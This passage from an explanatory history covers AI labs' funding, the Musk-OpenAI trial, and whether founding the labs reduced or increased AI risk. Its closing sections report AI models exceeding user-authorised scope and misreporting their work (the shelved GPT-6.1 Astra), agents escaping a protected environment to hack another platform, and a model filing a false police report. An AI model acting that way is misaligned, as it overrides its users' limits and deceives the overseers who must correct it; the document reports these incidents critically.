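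OpenAI has raised far more money than it first expected to need. In 2017 Sutskever thought AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware, and in 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion in total. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* reports that Altman testified in 2026 that the company had raised around $175 billion. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts its value that May at $852 billion.

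### Anthropic's investors

Anthropic's founders had seen all this at OpenAI, so they started with a for-profit company and looked for investors who shared their fears. Tallinn's 2021 round also included Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then effective altruism's most famous donor. His trading firm, Alameda Research, had given money to OpenAI in 2018.

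The two rounds raised $704 million, about five times the cash OpenAI had collected as a nonprofit. People worried about AI were evidently willing to invest far more than they had donated, although by 2022 they also had GPT-3 as evidence that the technology worked.

About $500 million of the second round came from FTX, which collapsed that November. Prosecutors traced the money to FTX's customers, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Amodei has said that he noticed warning signs and gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and no board seat. These terms kept Bankman-Fried from controlling Anthropic, but they didn't let Anthropic control who owned the shares later. FTX's administrators sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay customers, and the buyers, who included an Abu Dhabi fund, did not necessarily share the original investor's worries about AI.

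By then Anthropic had turned for money to the companies that sell it computing power. Google invested $300 million in early 2023. By early 2025 it had committed about $3 billion in total, and Amazon had committed $8 billion. Much of this money returns to them as payment for computing power, as Microsoft's did. Both companies also compete with Anthropic, and neither was among the founders who started it to make AI safe.

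In 2023, as these investors arrived, Anthropic created a special class of shares for the trust that can now elect most of its board. Google held about 14% of the company by 2025 but had no votes and no board seat. These terms are stronger than those DeepMind got from Google, which bought it outright. But Anthropic still depends on Google and Amazon for computing, which gives both companies influence without votes.

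The need for money also changed which investors Anthropic would accept. In July 2025 *Wired* published a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, although this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Qatar's state investment fund joined a $13 billion round two months later.

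Anthropic, now worth about $1 trillion, has since filed to go public. A public company can't choose its shareholders by their views on AI, so any protection for the mission has to come from the founders' votes and the trust.

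## Did the founders believe what they said?

The founders' fear of AGI helped them hire researchers and raise billions of dollars, so critics have often suspected that it was partly advertising. Three kinds of evidence bear on this: whether the founders said the same things in private as in public, what they gave up for the mission, and what they did when the mission conflicted with their interests.

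None of these tests is perfect. A private email may still be written to persuade its reader, and Sam Altman's 2015 emails about AI went to Elon Musk, a billionaire who already feared it. A pay cut may be an investment if it comes with a stake in something that could become valuable. Conduct is the best test, but a founder can nearly always argue that a profitable choice also served the mission, because a richer lab can do more safety research.

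The founders said that AGI was dangerous, and they also promised to build it for everyone's benefit and not their own. Someone could believe AGI was dangerous and still break that promise. The evidence that came out in court is mostly about the promise.

### Brockman's diary

Greg Brockman's private notes, which Musk calls a diary, come closest to a statement made without an audience. They became public through Musk's lawsuit, and Fortune (2026) called them the most damaging piece of evidence that OpenAI's leaders had lied to Musk.

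A court order of January 2026, which FindLaw reproduces, quotes the main entries. In September 2017, while Musk was demanding control of a new for-profit company, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". (Sherwood News dates this entry to August 2018, but Musk had left the board six months earlier, so the court's date fits better.) Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that same September that they had been thinking about the money, so the only new information in the entry is the amount.

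The entries from November are harder to explain. By then Altman and Brockman had sent word to Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, and Brockman and Sutskever had shown him ways to raise more donations. But after a meeting on 6 November, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. He did not want to tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected Musk to say, "correctly", that they hadn't been honest with him. Some days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

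These notes are strong evidence that Brockman wanted a for-profit company while Musk believed otherwise, but weaker evidence that Brockman cared only about money. In the same notes he wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt", which someone who cared only about money would be unlikely to tell himself. None of the entries quoted in the order suggests that he thought the danger of AGI was invented, though the judge was choosing passages about corporate structure and had no reason to quote his views on safety.

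OpenAI created its for-profit company sixteen months later, not three. Altman had sent Musk draft terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. But according to the order, no evidence suggests that Altman told him how high the profit cap was, or that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved to the new company.

Brockman testified on 4 and 5 May 2026. *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* reports that he accused Musk's side of having "cherrypicked" his notes, and that he often repeated "we were solving for the mission". His stake in OpenAI was by then worth nearly $30 billion, about thirty times the $1 billion he had wondered about in 2017. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked why he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit. Sherwood News reports that Brockman hesitated, then said he had asked Altman how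 to donate and was waiting for an answer.

The trial also showed that Brockman gave up less for the mission than his 2016 salary of $175,000 suggests. *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that he was paid an additional $10 million stake in Altman's family office, which manages Altman's personal wealth. Musk learned of this in 2017, when he asked. The stake gave Brockman a financial tie to Altman while he was helping to decide whether Altman or Musk should run the company.

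### Musk, Altman and Sutskever in court

Musk told the jury the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also testified that he had supported a for-profit arm, but not one that overshadowed the nonprofit (KTVU, *Live updates*, 2026). That position is coherent, and he asked for any damages to go to the charity instead of to himself.

Musk's conduct fits his stated fear of AI less well. In 2017 he wanted a majority stake in OpenAI and initial control of it, and later he wanted to merge it with Tesla. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk also wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death. Altman was Musk's opponent in the lawsuit, although he testified under oath. In March 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a pause and incorporated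 xAI, his own AI company. OpenAI argued that he was suing mainly to damage a competitor. Musk may well be afraid of AI, but he has repeatedly responded by seeking control of an AI company.

Much of the trial concerned Altman's honesty. Molo asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. "I have heard people say that," Altman replied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He told the court he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Fortune (2026) reported. Musk's lawyers cited testimony against Altman from Sutskever, Mira Murati, and Helen Toner, a former board member.

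Sutskever gave the most serious evidence in a deposition in October 2025. He confirmed that in 2023 he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He also said that much of the material had come from Murati and that he had not checked it with other people involved.

Altman could have misled his colleagues and still feared AGI, so this testimony doesn't settle what he believes, but it does make his assurances weaker evidence than his documents. According to FindLaw's text of the order, in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Altman shared plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is a legal term for a charity's assets enriching insiders or investors. Yet in June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that the board could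 fire him and that he thought this was important.

He may have changed his mind between those dates, and the nonprofit still appoints the company's board. But anyone who joined OpenAI in 2022 because a charity controlled it would have wanted to know about the plan.

### A verdict about dates

The jury never decided whether there had been a betrayal. Musk's fraud claims, which bore most directly on whether the founders had lied, survived the January order, but by late April his case had narrowed to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and also dismissed the related claim against Microsoft.

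The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit. The court therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman betrayed OpenAI's founding mission. OpenAI can't cite the verdict as proof that the two men kept their promises, and Musk was wrong to say afterwards that there was "no question" they had stolen a charity. The January order doesn't help him much either, because a judge deciding whether a case should go to trial has to read the evidence in the way that most favours the side seeking the trial.

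Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities" (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). No ruling on such an appeal has been reported. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued is a question of fact, and the judge said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The appeal xAI filed in July is in a separate trade-secret case (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

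### Four moves in two essays

Some scholars have looked for the founders' motives in their public writing. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and sounds like a prophecy, while Amodei's is about ten times longer and reads more like a scientific review. Barkett found the same four rhetorical moves in both.

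- Self-exemption. The writer criticises grand prophecy and then prophesies. Amodei is put off by AI leaders who act "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", but goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness.
- Teleological naturalization. The writer presents a series of human choices as the natural course of history. Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces years of expensive decisions to the words "deep learning worked".
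- Qualified acknowledgment. The writer admits a risk but doesn't let it change the conclusion. Altman grants that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", then says that the upside is tremendous. On lost jobs, he points out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- Implicit indispensability. The writer describes a future that only a company like his could deliver, while hardly mentioning the company. Amodei names Anthropic twice, and neither essay discusses investors or revenue.

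Barkett doesn't accuse either man of bad faith. Barkett attributes what they say to their position, arguing that a company building a powerful technology, with little regulation and a suspicious public, needs a story that makes its role look natural. Two competitors have strong reasons to sound different from each other, so Barkett takes the structure their stories share as a sign that they reflect more than personal style.

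Two essays are a small sample, though, and Barkett did not study how readers responded to them. Both men set out to describe the benefits of AI, which partly explains the optimism, and Amodei also published a long essay on the dangers in January 2026. Barkett's example of self-exemption in Altman's essay is a single sentence conceding that there are risks, which is hard to distinguish from qualified acknowledgment. Running an AI company can't fully explain the language of inevitability either, because the founders inherited it from earlier writers. Hans Moravec and Vernor Vinge were using it by 1993, when neither had an AI company to defend.

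### Hype or ideology?

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is more sceptical of the founders. It describes "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date. Hardly anyone can check that promise now, so money keeps coming in, whereas people lose interest in ordinary hype if what it promises soon doesn't arrive.

The paper lists nine uncertainties that keep this going. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Venture capitalists can profit from this vagueness because vague promises are easy to revise. Warnings of catastrophe help them as much as promises of abundance, because the warnings make the technology look powerful and its makers look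 like responsible guardians. One example in the paper is Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers identity checks and financial services for a world changed by AI, so he would be selling both AI and a remedy for problems it creates.

This describes the fundraising of the 2020s better than it describes the beginnings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shane Legg were writing about the danger of AGI when the field attracted almost no investment. The promises are also easier to check than the paper suggests. It includes Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 among the predictions that make the date so uncertain, but he has kept to roughly the same date since 2011. The paper also calls AGI "almost entirely speculative", which has become less accurate as AI has learned to do more kinds of intellectual work.

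Belsunces Gonçalves also treats people with opposite aims as part of one political programme. Yudkowsky wants to shut AI development down, while the investor Marc Andreessen has called slowing it a form of murder. Calling for a shutdown would be a poor way to attract venture capital. The paper places the open letter of March 2023 six days after a Senate hearing that took place that May, which weakens its account of how the publicity built up.

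The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered a different explanation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the pursuit of AGI and that their ideal of enhanced, superior minds descends from eugenics. Julian Huxley, for example, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society. They add that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined task. They would prefer researchers to build systems for specific purposes.

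According to this account, the founders believe what they say, and their beliefs are the problem. This conflicts with the idea that fear of AGI is only a marketing device, although critics of the labs often use both arguments together.

Gebru and Torres are right about much of the network. DeepMind's founders met their first big investor through the Singularity Summit, and effective altruists supplied Anthropic with staff and money. But in 2023 James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that an earlier version of the argument read like a conspiracy theory and ignored transhumanists on the political left. The writer Ozy Brennan argued in *Asterisk* that the seven movements disagree too much to count as one. Tracing ideas to eugenics also doesn't show whether they are true. And the bundle includes both people who founded labs and people who want to close them, so it is a poor guide to what its members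 do.

### The case for sincerity

The best evidence that the founders meant what they said about danger is that several of them said it when they had little to gain. Legg published a post on safe AGI in 2009, a year before DeepMind was founded. He also kept fairly quiet about the danger because he feared starting an arms race, and someone using the danger as advertising would hardly have done that. Yudkowsky spent years planning to build a machine, then turned against it because he came to fear it.

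The private record also matches the public one. In the 2015 and 2017 emails, which the founders had no reason to think anyone else would read, they worried about safety and about an AGI dictatorship. The January order lists their fear of AI among the facts that neither side disputed. The lack of dispute is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Musk and OpenAI both wanted the jury to believe they had cared about safety from the beginning.

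The founders also made some real sacrifices. Several early researchers gave up a good deal of pay. Anthropic held back its chatbot in 2022 and lost the market to OpenAI. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which doesn't fit simple greed, though he may have wanted influence more than money. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. They have yet to give most of that money, but the pledge is a much clearer commitment than Brockman's answer in court.

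It's therefore unlikely that the founders invented the whole story. The evidence that they believed what they said is strongest for Legg and Anthropic's founders. It is weaker for Altman and Musk, whose first known warnings came in 2014 and 2015, when AI was already attracting a lot of money.

### A belief that flatters the believer

A middle view is that the founders were sincere but believed the argument for building too easily because it gave them the leading role. An experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues shows how this can happen. They gave pairs of people the same papers from a lawsuit, made one the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to agree on a settlement. When people learned their roles before reading the papers, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they read the papers first. The people who learned their roles first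 were sincere about what they thought was fair, but knowing their side had changed how they read the evidence.

Many founders may have started with a fear of AGI, but they often already had a role in mind for themselves when they accepted the other premises for building it: that their own group would be more careful, and that nobody could stop the others. In two essays in early 2015, Altman called for regulation and research. By late June he had a plan in which he would help govern the lab that built AGI.

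Private letters full of fear can't distinguish this from plain sincerity, since both would produce them. Other situations can.

| Situation | If the fear is a sales pitch | If the belief is sincere but self-serving | If the belief is plainly sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing privately before AGI attracts money | Shows no fear | Shows fear | Shows fear |
| An equally careful rival pulls ahead | Keeps competing | Finds faults in the rival and keeps competing | Helps the rival or stops |
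| The founder's own condition for stopping comes true | Ignores it | Reinterprets it | Stops |
| Someone offers outside oversight with real power | Refuses | Agrees in principle but objects to the details | Accepts |

The evidence on the last three rows is mixed. DeepMind's founders proposed a board on which they would have held only three of nine seats, which favours plain sincerity. Demis Hassabis's reported refusal to join forces with OpenAI if either lab got close to AGI favours self-serving belief, although he had reason to distrust the offer. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, when keeping it would have hurt the company far more than in 2023. Self-serving belief predicts this, but an honest person could also have decided that the original promise was a mistake.

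The pattern across the labs is more telling, because people who lost faith in one lab's leaders repeatedly concluded that the world needed another lab, with themselves in charge. Musk helped to start OpenAI because he distrusted Google, then started xAI after he came to distrust OpenAI. Amodei's group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Sutskever tried to remove Altman, then left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. If the heads of four labs each think their own is the most careful, at least three of them are wrong. Honest people could make this mistake, because they know their own precautions better than anyone else's, but it's suspicious that they so regularly err in their own favour.

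Some of their colleagues had the same fears but responded differently. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit for alignment research. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Neither started a company to build AGI, so the fear alone doesn't compel people to build it.

Notes like Brockman's, written by the other founders when they decided to continue, would be better evidence. A founder who was reasoning honestly should have written down before the decision what would persuade him to stop, then checked whether it had happened. Brockman's published notes from 2017 are about who would control the company and how much it might be worth.

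## Did founding these labs reduce the danger or increase it?

The founders may have increased the danger even if they were sincere. Judging whether they did requires comparing AI in 2026 with what it would have been if nobody had founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The labs clearly added to the number of companies racing towards AGI, and they almost certainly brought it closer, though it is uncertain by how much. They also did a large share of the world's safety research and made governments pay attention sooner. Nobody can yet say whether those benefits were worth the lost time, because that depends on whether the systems of the next few years turn out to be safe.

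### AI in 2026 without the labs

Much of modern AI came from outside these labs. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017. The same year, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported that a model's error falls along a power law as its training data grows, two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws. In May 2021 Google demonstrated LaMDA, a chatbot that could hold an open-ended conversation, but did not offer it to the public. Nvidia had customers for faster chips in gaming and scientific computing, and people kept publishing text online that a model could learn from.

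Large language models would therefore almost certainly exist in 2026 without the three labs. Google would probably lead, its models would probably be weaker than today's, and far fewer people would have heard that AI might kill everyone. Many of the same researchers would have worked on these models. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei both came to OpenAI from Google, and they might have made some of their later discoveries if they had stayed at Google, though probably more slowly.

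The answer also depends on which lab one removes, because each new lab was partly a reaction to an earlier one.

| If nobody had founded | Probably also missing in 2026 | Probably still there |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | OpenAI in its present form, and the labs its former leaders started | Google's other AI lab and the Transformer |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence | DeepMind and some kind of Google chatbot |
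| Anthropic | Claude, and perhaps the labs' published safety policies | OpenAI, ChatGPT and Google's response to it |

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had worried about an arms race from the start, though the founders could hardly have known that their company would provoke a rival that would later split. That rival, OpenAI, was the first competitor to join the race out of fear of AGI, and it did so largely because of DeepMind.

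### How much time did they cost?

Suppose AI improves through better research and better hardware, and that hardware improves on its own schedule. Research multiplies a model's effective computing power by a each year, and hardware multiplies it by h. Losing d years of research then delays any given level of ability by

delay = d × log a / (log a + log h)

If research and chips contribute equally to AI progress, losing two years of research delays AI by only one year, because better chips make up for the other year. This is the best argument that the labs mattered less than people think.

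However, like the hardware-overhang defence of early scaling, the formula leaves out the effect of demand on chip production. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $15 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, and about $115 billion two years later. Companies would have bought more AI chips anyway, but probably not that many. If money for hardware follows success in research, then losing two years of research delays progress by close to two years.

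If none of the three labs had been founded, a delay of one to three years seems a reasonable guess. Six months or five years would also fit the evidence, since nobody knows how long Google would have waited to release its chatbot.

### ChatGPT's effect on competition

ChatGPT was a small technical step. OpenAI took a type of language model it already had, trained it with human feedback to hold a conversation, and put it on a free web page on 30 November 2022. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million users after two months.

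In Mallaby's account, OpenAI hurried the release of ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a similar product. Anthropic was holding Claude back to avoid a race, but OpenAI had no way of knowing that. If the account is right, Anthropic helped to start the race anyway, because OpenAI feared the chatbot it had built.

Google's managers declared an internal emergency within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the company announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine the same week, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google had a good commercial reason for caution, because wrong or offensive answers could damage a search business that people trusted, but ChatGPT gave it a stronger reason to hurry. Mallaby concludes that the incentives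 to move gradually collapsed once consumers had embraced the product.

There might have been a race even without ChatGPT, since somebody else would probably have had a popular chatbot within a year or two. Meta had released a public chatbot called BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, and in November it put out a science model, Galactica, which it withdrew after three days of complaints. But OpenAI was the first to have a popular chatbot, while the other company best able to do it was still holding back.

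### The number of competitors

We can judge the labs' effect on competition with the most confidence. Demis Hassabis wanted one project with no serious rival, and OpenAI's founders set out to prevent that. His hope was already in doubt, since Google ran a second AI lab besides DeepMind and Facebook had started one in 2013. But those labs belonged to companies that mainly wanted better products, while OpenAI shared DeepMind's goal of building AGI.

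Founding these labs then led to more rivals. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 and argued that a "maximally curious" AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting and so want to preserve it. This is a poor safety plan, since people also experiment on things they find interesting. xAI soon intensified the competition for computing power by installing 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, and getting them running in 122 days, a speed that impressed the rest of the industry. The company has since become part of SpaceX.

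Sutskever tried harder to avoid the pressures he had known at OpenAI. When he and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. A lab with no products has no launch dates to meet, but it also has no ordinary users to report what its models do wrong, and outsiders cannot see how close it is to superintelligence. By November 2025 Sutskever put more weight on releasing AI gradually than he had before. His company had raised about $3 billion by then, so it was drawing money and researchers into the field whether or not it sold anything.

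In November 2026 four nonprofits sued the five companies they regard as the leading American developers of frontier AI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Three of those five AI efforts come from OpenAI or from people who fell out with its leaders. Jaan Tallinn called this spread of labs proliferation while he was funding some of it. If rivalry makes developers less careful, as it usually does in the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding these competitors is the clearest harm the founders did.

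In their defence, the extra labs did make it less likely that one company would control AGI, which was OpenAI's original purpose.

### Safety research

The labs' founders and staff developed several of the main methods for making AI systems behave as intended. In 2017 researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, jointly published the paper that made learning from human feedback practical, even though the two labs were already rivals.

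Perrigo reports that in May 2024 Anthropic researchers identified millions of "features" in a version of Claude. Each feature is a combination of artificial neurons that stands for a single concept, and the researchers could change how Claude behaved by switching features on and off. Amodei compared this to scanning someone's brain instead of interviewing them, which would matter a great deal if a model ever tried to hide what it could do.

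Former lab staff have also strengthened outside checks on the labs. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, founded METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind, became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute.

Without the labs, university groups and small nonprofits would have done some of this work, but they couldn't have trained a frontier model to study. However, much of the work is about problems that the labs' own models created. The labs made the world safer only if they brought forward the methods for controlling dangerous AI by more years than they brought forward dangerous AI itself. The number of safety papers and citations can't be used to estimate how much sooner those methods arrived.

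Researchers' own assessments of their progress are discouraging. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as believing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki has an incentive to present OpenAI's safety work favourably, which makes his view more convincing.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

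Safety research has to keep up with capabilities, and progress in capabilities seems to have sped up at one lab. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its staff looked at internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

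When AI progress runs at twice its old speed, a one-year safety project has to cope with what would have been two years of progress. The speedup is an early form of the feedback that I. J. Good described in 1965, though people still direct the work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead. He writes that, by a simple extrapolation, AI might be able to improve itself without people in less than a year.

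The estimate is quite uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if one includes other labs' models. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, which are the easiest for AI to improve on.

The 80% figure is also open to dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computers to test their ideas. He uses a model in which

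progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If labour and compute grow together, each only has to double, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's own share is below half. AI could still be the indirect cause if the company bought the computers because AI had made its researchers faster. Even then, the distinction matters for policy, because a government can limit computers more easily than ideas.

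Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the reason. She thought Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

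The episode is evidence for both sides. Anthropic let outsiders examine private data and publish an awkward conclusion, which a less careful company might not have allowed. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is sensible in a race, but it also means the public can learn less about how near the danger is as more competitors join.

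### A model that OpenAI did not release

Labs that fear AI sometimes withhold a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope of what users had authorised, and the other whether it reported truthfully on what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

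Giving up the model was a better sign than a written policy, because OpenAI had expected to sell it. Customers would have wanted it because it was supposed to be much better at working without human help. But a tendency to exceed its instructions and misreport them would have mattered most in that kind of work.

But the sacrifice was fairly small. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also had a reason to avoid an agent that lies about its work, so commercial interest and safety mostly favored the same decision.

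A more basic problem with counting such decisions as a benefit of founding the labs is that without OpenAI, there would have been no GPT-6.1 Astra to hold back. A lab makes the world safer by shelving a model only if a less careful developer would otherwise have built and released a similar one. That may well be true by 2026, when several companies are close behind each other, but it was much less true in 2022, when Anthropic held back Claude and hardly anyone outside the founders' own circle had a comparable model.

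### Warnings to governments

The labs' founders have repeatedly warned governments, but ChatGPT probably did more to get governments' attention. Perrigo writes that it alerted regulators to something Amodei had worried about for years. In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that systems able to "create large-scale destruction" might exist as soon as 2025. That date was somewhat early, but by June 2026 the American government was worried enough about the abilities of Anthropic's strongest models to freeze them overnight with an export-control order. According to Axios, the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules.

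Governments had more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release to write rules for AI, but the United States Congress had still not regulated it by November 2026. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If these institutions work at a fixed speed, a lab that makes AI arrive sooner leaves them less time to act, and an early warning helps only if it comes far enough ahead of the danger for them to respond.

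The labs have not always asked for caution either. While Anthropic was asking for safeguards, Jack Clark told a forum at the Capitol that underestimating China on AI would be "a chronically stupid thing" to do, and he and Amodei urged the United States to stay ahead. Some critics also suspect that the big labs want rules that would hurt smaller competitors, which Amodei denies. Nobody has measured whether politicians remembered the warnings about danger or those about China, but they would have heard less of both without the labs.

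### The founders ask to slow down

In July 2026 Hassabis published a plan for a body that could do what his own company had failed to do alone. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes an American standards body modelled on the organisation that polices Wall Street brokers, with industry paying most of the cost:

- The body would set benchmarks, and any model above them would count as frontier-class, whatever country it came from.
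- Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release.
- Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.
- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

The plan corrects some of the faults in DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google. It has a measurable trigger for testing, and someone outside the company would eventually enforce the result. Axios reports that Hassabis also wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board. But he didn't say what would trigger a slowdown, only that it would happen "if deemed necessary". Testing before release also doesn't cover a model that a lab uses internally to build the next one, which is where METR found the acceleration.

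Hassabis wrote that the field was "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and was not giving itself enough time. This is close to an admission that DeepMind's plan for a long lead had failed.

On 12 September, days after an employee had quit over safety, Amodei went further and published an essay calling for slower AI progress worldwide, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He also warned that swarms of AI agents might take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Isaac (2026) reported in The New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed.

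Amodei's position had changed a lot. In January he had written that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and that he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop. In September, four men who had spent years competing with one another, and in some cases suing one another, took the same side in public almost at once. Their agreement also counts against the old belief that coordination was hopeless, at least among the American labs. But they gave up little by agreeing, since it is much easier to say that everyone should slow down than to slow down first.

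### The warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world, Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon".

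The plaintiffs also cite actual incidents. In July 2026, they say, hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked into another company's platform, and OpenAI did not discover this for days. They add that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These harms are tiny compared with extinction, but they are the kind of control failures the founders had predicted, and they happened at the labs that were supposed to be careful.

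According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that developing AGI is itself an unlawful business practice, as is letting AI systems improve themselves. If a court agreed, the work that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were founded to do would be illegal in California. No court had ruled on the argument by mid-November, and the plaintiffs' request is so broad that a judge may well refuse it even if some of their claims succeed. An order against five American companies would also leave foreign developers free to continue.

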